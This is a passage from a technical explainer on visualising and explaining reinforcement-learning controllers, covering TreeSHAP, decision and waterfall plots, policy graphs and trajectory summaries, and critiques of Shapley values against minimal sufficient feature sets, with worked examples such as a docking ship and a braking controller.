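Doing this directly means walking through the tree once for every set of known features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. TreeSHAP, developed by Lundberg and colleagues, gets the same result in a single pass. At each test, the sets that include the tested feature follow the state's own branch, and the rest divide between the two branches in proportion to the training records that took each one. The program tracks the share of sets that reaches each node, separately for each set size because the Shapley formula weights sets by size. At each leaf, it uses these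 shares to calculate how much the leaf's value adds to the score of each feature tested on the way there.

For a tree with L leaves, depth D and M features, the work grows in proportion to LD² instead of L2ᴹ. Lundberg and colleagues report that a model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 features takes 0.08 seconds to explain. The saving matters less for many controllers. The ship's tree, for example, uses eight features, so a computer could go through all 256 sets of them. The shapiq package now uses newer algorithms for the same kinds of score.

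TreeSHAP can also give a score to a feature the path never tests. Suppose the obstacle is far away but closing fast, and the tree first tests whether the obstacle is near. The path has one test, the output is 0, and the path scores are −20 for distance and 0 for speed. The Shapley values are −30 for distance and +10 for speed. Speed gets +10 because, if the distance were unknown, learning that the obstacle was closing fast would raise the expected force from 20 to 40. Both sets of scores add up to −20, but the path scores describe the tests the tree applied, while the Shapley values also depend on branches outside the path.

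The result of 30 and 30 depends on the four combinations being equally common. If both conditions hold in 40% of the records, neither in 40%, and each alone in 10%, TreeSHAP's walk through the tree gives 36 to whichever feature comes first and 12 to the other. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) proves that a feature's score can be positive in one tree and negative in another that makes the same predictions. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that path scores have the same defect, but that scores computed by filling in unknown features from background data, without regard to the known ones, depend only on the tree's outputs. SHAP offers both kinds of Shapley value, so a plot's caption needs to state which kind the plot shows.

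Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people, recruited online without regard to expertise, to divide the 60 points in the fever-and-cough example. The most common answer was an equal split. Some people gave more to the feature at the root, and fewer still gave more to the lower feature, which is how path scores divide the points. This is evidence that people find the equal split natural in a simple case, but it has no bearing on whether Shapley values identify what a controller depends on.

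### Scores from the formula in the leaf

TreeSHAP in its original form expects a single fixed value in each leaf, but the leaves of the docking ship's tree hold linear formulas. Gjærum and colleagues take their scores from those formulas. If wᵢ is the weight of feature i in the leaf and xᵢ its current value, the score is

$$I_i = \frac{w_i x_i}{\sum_f |w_f x_f|}$$

Each command needs only eight multiplications and a division for each score, so the explanations can keep up with the ship in real time.

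The braking tree has constants in its leaves, so every weight is zero, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the method cannot explain even this simple controller. It would give scores if the leaf for near and fast obstacles instead held the formula 50 + 10 × closing speed − distance. At a closing speed of 4 metres per second and a distance of 10 metres, the force is again 50 + 40 − 10 = 80. The two products are 40 and −10, and dividing each by the sum of their absolute values, 50, gives scores of 0.8 for speed and −0.2 for distance.

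Neither feature gets credit for the constant of 50, which is the largest part of the force. The two tests on the path also get no credit, although failing either one would send the state to a leaf where the force is zero. Distance gets a small negative score, even though the controller would not brake at all if the obstacle were far away. Gjærum and colleagues accept that the path should probably count, but they warn against simply adding it in, because even a tree that cannot be reduced further may contain irrelevant tests.

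A feature whose value is zero scores zero, whatever its weight. When the ship points in exactly the right direction, its heading error is zero and has no bar in the plot, even in a leaf where an error of a few degrees would produce a strong correction. This is reasonable if the operator wants to know what is contributing to the command at that moment, but misleading if they want to know what the command depends on.

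The scores also depend on where each scale has its zero. Suppose the distance sensor sits 10 metres further back, so every reading is 10 metres larger. The refitted formula, "60, plus 10 times the closing speed, minus the distance", gives the same force as before in every situation, but the scores change from 0.8 and −0.2 to about 0.67 and −0.33. In a linear formula with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean, so shifting the scale does not change it. Zero is a natural reference for the ship's heading error and its offset from the berth, but less so for the distance to an obstacle, where it means a collision.

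Because of the division, the absolute scores always add up to one. A gentle correction and full thrust therefore produce bars of the same total length, so the plot has to show the size of the command somewhere else.

### Force, waterfall and decision plots

SHAP can plot Shapley values in several layouts that start from a base value, normally the mean output, and end at the output for a given case. A force plot places the Shapley values end to end along a horizontal axis, with features that raise the output on one side and features that lower it on the other. By default, SHAP labels only features whose absolute Shapley value exceeds 5% of the sum of all absolute Shapley values. The horizontal format becomes crowded when many features matter.

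A waterfall plot gives each feature its own row. In the braking example, the plot starts at 20 at the bottom, one bar raises the value to 50, and another raises it to 80. The largest scores are at the top, and if there are more than ten rows, SHAP merges the smallest into one row.

Changing a feature can alter the output by a different amount than its bar shows. The bar for "near" is 30, but moving the obstacle away would reduce the force by 80. In the notebook for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, a model predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, and a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers one person's predicted chance. The waterfall plot cannot show what a different gain would have done. A second plot, covering many people, is needed to show that small gains lower the prediction more than no gain at all.

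A decision plot lists the features up the vertical axis and shows the model's output on the horizontal axis. A line starts from the base value at the bottom, moves left or right by each feature's score in turn, and reaches the model's output at the top. This is the plot most easily mistaken for a path through a tree. SHAP orders the features by importance unless the user chooses another order, such as one that groups similar cases together.

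The bends in this line mark where feature scores are added, not tests in a tree. In the braking example the line goes from 20 to 50 to 80, where 50 is the base value plus one of the two scores. No node in either tree has a mean of 50, and the expected force when one feature is known is 40. The same plot would work for a neural network, which has no tree.

The order of the features also affects the shape of the line. SHAP's notebook on decision plots shows one person's line in a plot of 20 people and then by itself, where it looks different. The scores are the same, but the program has re-sorted the features by their importance for that one person. Anyone comparing two decision plots therefore needs to use the same feature order in both.

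Decision plots are more useful for comparing many cases, because similar lines form bundles and unusual ones stand out. They can also show one line for each output of a model, as in SHAP's example with five grades of heart disease. For a controller with a few discrete actions, the lines could show how the feature attributions add up for each action.

Path scores are the easiest to show on the tree itself, because each test has its own score. Adding the "+20" beside the first test and the "+40" beside the second to the root's value of 20 gives the leaf's value of 80. Each feature has only one Shapley value, so the two tests of falling speed on the LunarLander path would have to share one, and there would be nowhere on the path to show the value of a feature it never tests. A bar chart of the Shapley values beside the path avoids both problems.

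The bars and the path also need to describe the same function. Sieusahai and Guzdial apply TreeSHAP to the surrogate, so their scores and their tree do. Qian and colleagues trace the path through the surrogate but calculate the Shapley values for the original controller. For LunarLander the two broadly agree, since falling speed has the largest average score and is also the first feature the printed tree tests. But their LunarLander tree for the DQN controller chose a different action from the controller in 22% of states, and in those states the bars would explain a different action from the path.

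## How are whole trajectories drawn?

A path plot or bar chart covers one command at one moment. The docking ship's runs last up to 2,500 steps, and each step has five commands with eight feature scores each, so a single run can produce 100,000 scores. That is too many to read, so every way of drawing a trajectory leaves most of them out or merges them.

### Scores over time

Gjærum and colleagues designed one display for developers and another for the ship's operator. The developer's display stacks curves of the feature scores, the state features and the commands over the same time steps. In the command curves, shading fills the gap between the network's command and the tree's. The scores come from the tree, so where the gap is wide, they describe a command that the network did not give. A developer who notices an odd command can look up the ship's state at that step and see which features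 scored highest, but this takes too long while the ship is docking.

Some jumps in the score curves occur because the tree switches leaves, not because the ship's motion changes suddenly. For example, a tree might split at an obstacle distance of 30 metres. Above 30 metres, one leaf sets a thruster's force to 10 times the closing speed, minus the distance. Below 30 metres, another leaf sets it to 62, plus twice the closing speed, minus twice the distance. At a closing speed of 4 metres per second, both formulas give a force of 10 at the border. But as the ship crosses it, the score for speed drops from 0.57 to 0.12, and the score for distance drops from −0.43 to −0.88.

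In this example, the ship moves a few centimetres and the command stays the same, but the importance score for distance suddenly doubles. Gjærum and colleagues saw abrupt changes in both the scores and the tree's commands. The shading shows when the tree's command jumps and the network's does not, but it cannot show this jump in the score because the command does not change. A strip under the curves marking the active leaf would show it.

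The operator has only seconds to decide whether to intervene, has other instruments to watch, and may be hurt if the controller fails. The operator's display therefore draws the commands on a picture of the vessel, with the total force and turning moment, and reduces the scores to four bars. For each feature f, the program first adds up the absolute scores for the five commands a:

$$I^f = \sum_{a} |I_a^f|$$

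It then sums the features in groups. The two berth coordinates become "distance to berthing point", the three speeds become "velocity", and the obstacle's distance and direction become "obstacle". Heading has its own bar.

Suppose forward speed scores +0.5 for the force of each stern thruster and zero for the other commands, for a total of 1.0. The total is also 1.0 if it scores +0.5 for one thruster and −0.5 for the other, although it then pushes the two forces in opposite directions. If sideways speed adds 0.2 and turning speed 0.1, the velocity bar is 1.3. The bar would be the same length if the totals for forward and turning speed were swapped. It shows the operator that speed mattered, but not which speed or in which direction it pushed the forces. Gjærum and colleagues warn that a long velocity bar does not mean that the ship is moving fast.

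The absolute scores for each of the five commands add up to one, so the four bars add up to five before any rescaling. A thruster's angle therefore contributes a fifth of the total even when the thruster produces no force.

Colour can show whether a value is positive or negative. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (2021), Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering trained a network to drive a simulated car along a single-lane road with changing speed limits. The network's output ranges from −1 for maximum braking to 1 for maximum acceleration. Its seven inputs are the car's speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, and the values and distances of the next two limits within 150 metres.

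In one study, researchers let a trained network drive a new route and approximated each feature's Shapley value at every step. They then plotted each feature along the route, colouring its curve red where the feature raised the network's output, blue where it lowered the output and grey where it had little effect.

At 270 metres, for example, the base value is 0.08. The car's speed of 21.7 metres per second contributes −0.78, its previous acceleration 0.09, and the current limit of 33.3 metres per second 1.45. The other four features add about 0.16, for a total of 1.0, or full acceleration. The limit had risen shortly before, and it accounts for most of the output. (The colour scale stops at 1, so a score of 1.45 presumably looks no different from a score of 1.)

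Along the whole route, the speed curve is red when the car is slow and blue when it is fast. The curve for distance to the next limit turns blue at around 300 metres, as a lower limit approaches. Both patterns are consistent with sensible driving, but a red speed curve at very high speed would be a warning sign.

The curves for the limit after next are mostly grey, and Liessner and colleagues infer that these features seem less important to the controller. But on this route, two changes of limit never fell within 150 metres of the car at once, so the distance to the limit after next stayed at its maximum and its value repeated that of the next limit. The grey curves therefore cannot show whether the controller would use these features on a road with closely spaced limits.

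Separate curves become impractical for a robot with 180 laser distance readings. *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) instead coloured the readings by their Shapley scores on a live map of the robot's surroundings. When the robot drove between two columns, readings from the left column mostly pushed the steering to the right, and readings from the right column pushed it to the left. The scores for the outer walls looked random, which Remman and Lekkas suspect is because the controller had memorised the only map it trained on.

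The scores could also change drastically from one step to the next. They came directly from the network, so a change of leaf cannot explain these jumps. To make the map easier to read, Remman and Lekkas averaged the scores within clusters of neighbouring points, which they concede could hide some of the complexity. If half the scores in a cluster are 0.3 and the other half are −0.3, the average is zero and the cluster looks irrelevant. The ship's display avoids this cancellation by adding absolute values, but it doesn't show whether the scores were positive or negative.

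### Trees of possible futures

All these displays show steps that the controller has already taken. In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) instead draw a tree of what the controller may do next. Each node is an action, and each path from the root is a sequence of actions that could follow from the present state.

To build the tree, a program makes, say, 1,000 copies of the present state and applies the controller's chosen action to each in a simulator. The copies end up in different states because the outcomes are partly random. The program groups them by the action the controller would choose next and makes each group a node. If the controller would go left in 700 of the copies, right in 260 and up in 40, the three nodes have probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%. Each node also has an estimated return and a set of example states. The program repeats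 this process up to a depth limit.

To keep the tree narrow, the program starts with the most common action and adds others only until the mismatch with the controller is small enough. If it stops at "left" and "right", it assigns each of the other 40 copies to whichever action would lose less return by the controller's estimates. For those copies, the tree predicts an action the controller would not take.

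Each branch in a tree of futures is one way that events might unfold. Any path through it could happen, whereas a given state follows exactly one path through an ordinary decision tree. A tree of futures covers several steps ahead, but only from one starting state, and it requires a simulator.

It also contains no tests, so the viewer has to infer the controller's reasons from the states at each node. One controller that Mern and colleagues studied chooses the order in which cities start vaccinating during an epidemic. The average states at the nodes suggested that it prioritised cities with many people still susceptible rather than those with the most infections.

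Mern and colleagues tested the trees by restricting the controller to the actions in them. In the vaccination task, the average score fell only from −149.8 to −152.2. A linear surrogate made with LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, scored −184.2. In a small grid world, performance fell by 4.4% when one move in ten was random and did not fall when there was no randomness. The grid-world trees were only about four steps deep on average, and the unrestricted controller finished each run, so these figures are weak evidence about longer forecasts.

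Rare events are a bigger problem for safety. In the grid world, the program did not extend any node with fewer than 250 of the 1,000 copies. An event with a 5% probability would therefore appear as a node with nothing after it, or the program would merge it into another node. If the ship had a 5% chance of drifting towards the quay, the operator would want to see what came next.

### Maps of the state space

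A map can show how the controller behaves across many states. The simplest kind varies two features, holds the rest fixed and colours each point by the resulting action. Al-Tamari and Kadour drew one for their pole-balancing tree, with the pole's angle on one axis, its angular velocity on the other, and the cart's position and speed set to zero. The borders between regions of different force run diagonally because of the tree's "pole urgency" feature.

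The map shows what the tree does only when the cart is stationary and centred. For the docking ship, a map of two features would hold six others fixed, and trying ten values for each of those six would take a million maps. The method uses only the controller's outputs, so it works equally well for a network. Comparing the network's map with the tree's would show where their outputs differ for the chosen fixed values.

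Embeddings use all the features, or the activity of units inside the network, to plot each recorded moment as a point in two dimensions, with similar moments close together. The two common methods are t-SNE and UMAP. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes t-SNE as highlighting local neighbourhoods and UMAP as emphasising global structure. The axes have no units, and the plot doesn't show the features unless they are added as colours or labels.

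Luo, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, made t-SNE maps of images from a simulated drone's camera and coloured each image by the action the controller took. For a good controller, images of the same colour were mostly grouped together. For a barely trained one, the colours were scattered. A third controller never turned left, so its map had no green, the colour for left turns, though counting its actions would have revealed the same flaw.

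Maps of a network's internal activity can show differences that are not visible in its current action. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recorded the activity of a 64-unit layer over 100 episodes of a navigation task and used UMAP to plot the activity at each moment as a point. The points formed clusters that rarely mixed positions above a corridor with positions below it. Runs that took a shortcut often fell into different clusters from runs that took the long way round. The map alone cannot show whether these differences in activity affected the network's actions.

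With an embedding, a person has to find the groups and work out what their members have in common. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, automate this with a graph. Each node is a group of states, and each arrow shows an action and the probability of moving from one group to another.

Their program first groups recorded states by the action the controller takes. It then keeps splitting groups on yes-or-no features, choosing the feature with the largest absolute importance

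$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

where q₀ and q₁ are the average estimated returns in the group's states with the feature absent and present, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of those states. Suppose an obstacle is near in 20% of a group's states, and the average return is 5 there and 10 elsewhere. The importance is 5 × 0.4 = 2. A feature that divides the group in half, with average returns of 10 and 8, has an importance of 1, so the program splits on the obstacle. It stops when every remaining importance is small, then counts the recorded moves between groups to get the probabilities.

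The graph relies on the assumption that the next group depends only on the current one. Suppose the ship always turns left after entering a group of states from the north, and right after entering the same group from the south. If the two approaches are equally common, the graph gives each turn a probability of one half after either approach, so half of the routes it predicts never occur. Topin and Veloso acknowledge that the assumption introduces error but report that it works well in practice.

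In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) built a graph for a self-driving car from 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each, without access to the car's controller. They described each state with eleven readable features, such as whether the car's speed was low, medium or high and whether a pedestrian was ahead. They also listed possible aims, such as letting a pedestrian cross, and specified the states and actions that would fulfil each one.

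The "intention" for an aim is the probability, according to the graph, that the car will fulfil it. If the car has a 50% chance of reaching a crossing with a pedestrian and brakes there 80% of the time, that path contributes 0.4 to the intention.

The result forecasts behaviour; it does not measure an aim inside the controller. It also depends on how the researchers defined the aims. Their data did not include the colour of traffic lights, so they treated every light as red, and a car that correctly drives through a green light counts as failing to stop.

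### Selected moments

Another approach is to show only a few parts of the recorded runs. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the moments when the choice of action matters most. They define the importance of a state as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the gap in estimated return between the best and worst actions. For a controller that always takes the action with the highest estimate, this is the same as the weight that VIPER gives a state when fitting a tree.

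In experiments with Pac-Man players, the program ran 50 games and kept the five most important moments that were at least 50 steps apart. It turned each into a clip of 40 states, including ten after the key moment, so viewers could see what led up to it and what followed. The most important moments can all be alike, so a second version of the program compares each new moment with the most similar clip already chosen and keeps the more important of the two. People picked the better of two players more often after watching these clips than after watching randomly chosen ones.

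The clips do not show how common such moments are. The measure also depends heavily on the worst action, even if the controller would never take it. If three actions have estimated returns of 10, 9.9 and −50, the importance is 60, although the choice between the two good actions hardly matters. Amir and Amir point out that the measure may also miss important states when the controller is poor, because it uses the controller's own estimates. If a ship's controller had estimates of the danger near the quay that were too low, the summary could omit its riskiest moments.

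Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank whole runs instead. They multiply the same gap by a second term, R, and average the result over the run τ:

$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\Bigl[\max_{a'}Q(s,a')-\min_{a'}Q(s,a')\Bigr]\,R(s,a)$$

Of the several versions of R tested, V-Goal worked best. It measures how close the controller is to its goal by dividing the estimated return V(s) by its value in the final state and taking the absolute value. Suppose one run has gaps of 4 and 6, with R equal to 0.5 and then 1. Its importance is the average of gap times R, which is (2 + 6)/2 = 4. A run that hovers far from the goal, with gaps of 5 and R of 0.4 throughout, gets 2. Without R, both runs would get 5.

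Clifford F and colleagues collected runs throughout training, so their data included both good and bad ones. These are the averages for the five top-ranked LunarLander runs under each version:

| Second term R | Average reward | Average length (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None (gap alone) | 116.9 | 1,000 |
| Error in the predicted return | 117.4 | 1,000 |
| V(s) scaled to a known range | 120.6 | 1,000 |
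| Decisiveness of the controller | 121.3 | 871 |
| Advantage over the average action | 188.1 | 433 |
| V-Goal | 207.1 | 319 |

The limit is 1,000 steps, so the gap alone selected runs that never finished, while V-Goal selected quick landings. On Acrobot, where the controller swings up a two-part arm, the difference was tiny, at 68.8 steps compared with 70.0. V-Goal is also a doubtful measure there, because the controller loses a point at every step. If the estimates are accurate, V(s) is more negative further from the goal, so its absolute value, and therefore R, is larger there.

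To explain the top-ranked run, Clifford F and colleagues went through it step by step, each time forcing the controller to take a different action and then letting it continue as usual. Every alternative to the run chosen using V-Goal took longer on Acrobot and earned less reward on LunarLander. Some alternatives did better than the run chosen using the gap alone.

This shows that V-Goal found a good run, but sorting the runs by reward would also have found one, without estimating Q. Unsurprisingly, departures from an unusually good run make it worse. An operator is more likely to ask about a run that went badly, which this ranking would put near the bottom.

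Averaging over the run can also hide danger. With R at 1, a single step with a gap of 600 adds only 0.6 to the importance of a 1,000-step run. Clifford F and colleagues note that the ranking is less informative for a fully trained controller, because its runs are nearly all equally good. For these controllers, they suggest looking for the few critical states within one run, which is close to what HIGHLIGHTS already does.

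## Do the tests on the path, or the longest bars, show what decided the action?

A surrogate tree that gave the same output as the network in every possible state would have none of the fitting errors described earlier, but its paths could still be faulty explanations. A path can include tests that the action did not depend on. Likewise, the longest bar in a plot of Shapley values can belong to a feature that could have had any other value without changing the action.

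### Unnecessary tests on the path

A set of features is sufficient for an action if fixing them at their current values guarantees that action, whatever the other features are. For a controller π in state s, the set X is sufficient if

$$\pi(s') = \pi(s) \quad \text{for every state } s' \text{ with } s'_i = s_i \text{ for all } i \in X$$

It is a minimal sufficient set if dropping any one feature would break the guarantee.

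Take the earlier controller that brakes only when an obstacle is both near and closing fast, and a tree that tests distance first.

| Obstacle | Action | Features tested on the path | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| near, closing fast | brake | distance, speed | {distance, speed} |
| near, closing slowly | don't brake | distance, speed | {speed} |
| far, closing fast | don't brake | distance | {distance} |
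| far, closing slowly | don't brake | distance | {distance} or {speed} |

When the obstacle is near but closing slowly, the path has two tests, although the low speed alone guarantees that the controller won't brake. Testing speed first would shorten that path but add an unnecessary test to the path for a distant obstacle closing fast, so no tree for this controller avoids the problem. In the last row, the path is as short as possible but shows only one of two equally good reasons.

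The number of unnecessary tests on a path can grow with the number of features, as Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* using the OR function, which outputs 1 if any of its inputs is 1. A controller that stops a machine if any of 20 alarms is on computes this function. If the first alarm its decision tree tests is on, the machine stops. If it is off, the tree must still check the other 19 in the same way. The tree therefore has a path that tests all 20 alarms and finds only the last one on. That alarm was enough to stop the machine, so the other 19 tests are unnecessary. This is true whatever order the alarms are tested in, so even the smallest possible tree has such a path.

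Redundant paths are also common in practice. Izza and colleagues examined published "optimal sparse" trees, which programs build to be small, accurate and readable. Between 55% and 75% of the paths in these trees were redundant. One path tested five features when two were enough. In some trees for larger data sets, a path had over seven times as many unnecessary features as necessary ones.

A program can remove the unnecessary features quickly. It takes the features on the path one at a time and treats each as unknown. It walks through the tree, following every branch at tests on unknown features and only the branches consistent with the path at the other tests. If it can reach a leaf with a different output, it restores the feature. For an obstacle that is near but closing slowly, the program can drop distance, because both branches at the root lead to "don't brake". It cannot drop speed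 as well, because it could then reach a "brake" leaf. The running time is polynomial, growing in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features.

The shortened path keeps the tests themselves, such as "closing speed below 2 metres per second", so it applies to every state that follows the path. If a path contains several minimal sufficient sets, the one the program finds depends on the order in which it tries the features.

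For the docking ship's tree, we must also decide when two outputs count as the same, because its leaves hold formulas and the output is almost never identical in two states. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, count two numerical outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, practically every feature with a weight in the leaf's formula is necessary, including features that the path never tests. A path through a linear model tree can therefore show too few features as well as too many.

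### Long bars for irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, compare minimal sufficient sets with Shapley values. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature also never belongs to a minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the output.

Their main example is a tree with four yes-or-no features. The output is 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. All 16 combinations of feature values are equally common. For example, a thruster might fire only if the ship is unmoored and exactly one of three sensors detects something.

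Suppose the ship is unmoored and none of the three sensors detects anything, so the thruster doesn't fire. These three readings guarantee that result whether or not the ship is moored, and all three are necessary, since a detection by any one sensor could trigger the thruster. The three readings are therefore the only minimal sufficient set, and mooring is irrelevant. Yet mooring has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each sensor.

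The value of 0.172 is the average effect of learning that the ship is unmoored, over all the orders in which one could reveal the features. Mooring is equally likely to come after none, one, two or three of the sensors:

| Sensors already known to be silent | Expected output before | Expected output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
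| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column averages 11/64, or 0.172. The controller always has all three sensor readings, as in the bottom row, where mooring changes nothing.

The same can happen when the output is a quantity, such as a force. Létoffé and colleagues describe a tree that outputs 1 whenever its first feature is 1. Otherwise it outputs 1.5 if the second feature is 1 and −0.5 if it is 0. When both features are 1, the path tests only the first, which alone guarantees the output. But the first feature's Shapley value is zero, because revealing it first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, revealing it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, and the two effects cancel. The second feature scores 0.25 and so gets the longest bar, although it is irrelevant in this state.

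To find out how common such mismatches are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked every function of four yes-or-no features except the two whose output never changes, which leaves 65,534 functions with 16 states each. The right-hand column below shows their case counts divided by the total number of states.

| Mismatch | Functions with at least one case (%) | Share of all states (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7 | 74.6 |
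| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7 | 10.0 |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9 | 4.1 |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.9 | 0.16 |

Marques-Silva and Huang emphasise the percentages of functions, but a function counts even if only one of its 16 states is bad. The share of states is more informative for someone looking at a single plot. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in a tenth of states and ranks first in about one in 630. Most of the functions are also arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, which a trained controller is unlikely to resemble.

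Trees built for real tasks are better evidence. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), Shapley values ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 19.7% of the possible cases for a published medical tree and in about 17% for a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. In one of the medical cases, the patient's age and the absence of vomiting were together enough to determine the diagnosis. Petechiae (small spots under the skin) were irrelevant, but their score of −0.143 was about three times the size of vomiting's, 0.045. Both percentages count every possible case equally, including combinations of symptoms that are rare among patients.

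*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that functions with these mismatches exist for any larger number of features, though the proof does not establish how common they are.

These results concern exact Shapley values, which SHAP often only estimates. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), SHAP's ranking of the features almost never matched the exact ranking. TreeSHAP avoids sampling error, but it cannot remove mismatches already present in the exact values.

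### Do Shapley values answer a different question?

The arithmetic in the thruster example is correct. Knowing only that the ship is unmoored doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8, and a Shapley value is an average of such changes. Mooring's positive score also correctly indicates that being unmoored favours firing, even though the thruster stayed off. One can therefore reply that Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets measure different things and need not agree. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) makes a similar point about SHAP scores and a causality-based score, which are somewhat correlated but rest on different principles.

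Huang and Marques-Silva considered this reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* and rejected it. If the largest score can go to a feature that plays no part in keeping or changing the output, they cannot see what the scores could mean without misleading people. They also quote an early claim by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who introduced a version of the method in 2010, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero. Looking at the signs does not solve the problem either, because in 11.7% of the four-feature functions an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

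The claim about zero scores is true if "no influence" means that a feature never changes the output in any state. Mooring changes the output when exactly one sensor detects something, so its non-zero score is consistent with the theory. But an operator who asks why the thruster stayed off is asking about the present state, and the correct answer is that the sensors detected nothing. An operator who relied on the longest bar would check the mooring lines instead. The criticism therefore applies to the common practice of reading the bars as a ranking of what decided the action, but not to Shapley values as a summary of average effects.

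Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, blame the quantity that researchers divide among the features, not Shapley's formula. Létoffé and colleagues had already proposed replacing the expected output with a simple check for sufficiency:

$$v(C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the features in } C \text{ are sufficient} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They prove that a feature scores 0 if and only if it is irrelevant. In the thruster example, mooring scores 0 and each sensor scores 1/3, because the total becomes 1 only when all three sensors are known. In the two-feature tree, the first feature scores 1 and the second scores 0.

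An operator might want to know whether a feature raised or lowered a thruster's force, and by how much. The corrected scores do not show this, because they are never negative and always add up to 1.

The corrected Shapley values are also harder to compute. For some kinds of classifier, ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute, but computing the corrected ones is NP-hard. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, report that nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the exact corrected values. Their program, nuSHAP, estimates them from a sample of the possible orders.

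Checking whether a set is sufficient is fast for decision trees, but not for complex networks. For complex networks, nuSHAP checks only a sample of cases, so a set passes if no case in the sample contradicts it. This test is weak for continuous measurements. If only one recorded state has a speed of exactly 2.137 metres per second, that speed looks sufficient for whatever the controller did in that state. Marques-Silva and colleagues let the user treat nearby values as equal, but the result then depends on how close values must be to count as equal.

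A correction by Létoffé and colleagues needs less computation. It replaces the expected output with the probability that the output stays the same. They tested it on six small trees with more than two possible outputs. Ordinary SHAP scores ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 4 to 15 cases per tree, and the modified scores never did. But if the controller has only two actions, the modification can change only the signs of the scores, so mooring would still rank first in the thruster example.

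It is less clear how much the choice of score matters for typical models. The 2026 paper compares the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. Its conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two is too strong for decision trees, where the average overlap was 0.84 on one data set and 0.70 on the other. Both data sets have few features, so some overlap would arise by chance. The average ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 for the other models of tabular data and was zero for a network that classifies images of digits.

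### When features move together

The examples so far treat the features as independent, but a controller's inputs are usually related. A docking ship slows down as it approaches the berth, and a robot's joint angles determine where its gripper is. When inputs are related, Shapley values depend on how the program fills in the unknown features.

The two ways described earlier are called marginal, which draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones, and conditional, which uses only values that occur together with them. A third, the causal method, works out what would happen if someone set the known features to their current values, so that anything they influence changes too, but nothing that influences them does. In symbols, if f is the controller's output and S a random state, the three methods define v(C) as

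$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(s_C, S_{\bar C})\bigr], \qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr], \qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(S) \mid do(S_C = s_C)\bigr]$$

where $\bar C$ stands for the unknown features and "do" means setting a value, as opposed to observing it.

Imagine a robot arm whose gripper is close to a lever whenever its elbow is bent and far away whenever its elbow is straight. Each position is equally common. One controller outputs 10 if the gripper is close and 0 otherwise, and ignores the elbow. Another outputs 10 if the elbow is bent and 0 otherwise, and ignores the distance. The two always act alike. These are their scores when the elbow is bent and the gripper is close:

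| Method | Controller that uses distance | Controller that uses the elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | elbow 0, distance 5 | elbow 5, distance 0 |
| Conditional | elbow 2.5, distance 2.5 | elbow 2.5, distance 2.5 |
| Causal | elbow 2.5, distance 2.5 | elbow 5, distance 0 |

As before, only the marginal scores always identify the input the controller uses, and computing them requires running the controller on impossible states. A neural network is never trained on such states, so its outputs there may be arbitrary.

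The causal scores account for the elbow's effect on the gripper's position. If the controller uses distance, the elbow gets half the credit because bending it changes the distance. If the controller uses the elbow, distance gets no credit because changing the distance does not bend the elbow in the causal model. The marginal scores are useful for finding out which inputs the network reads, and the causal scores for finding out what moving the elbow would do.

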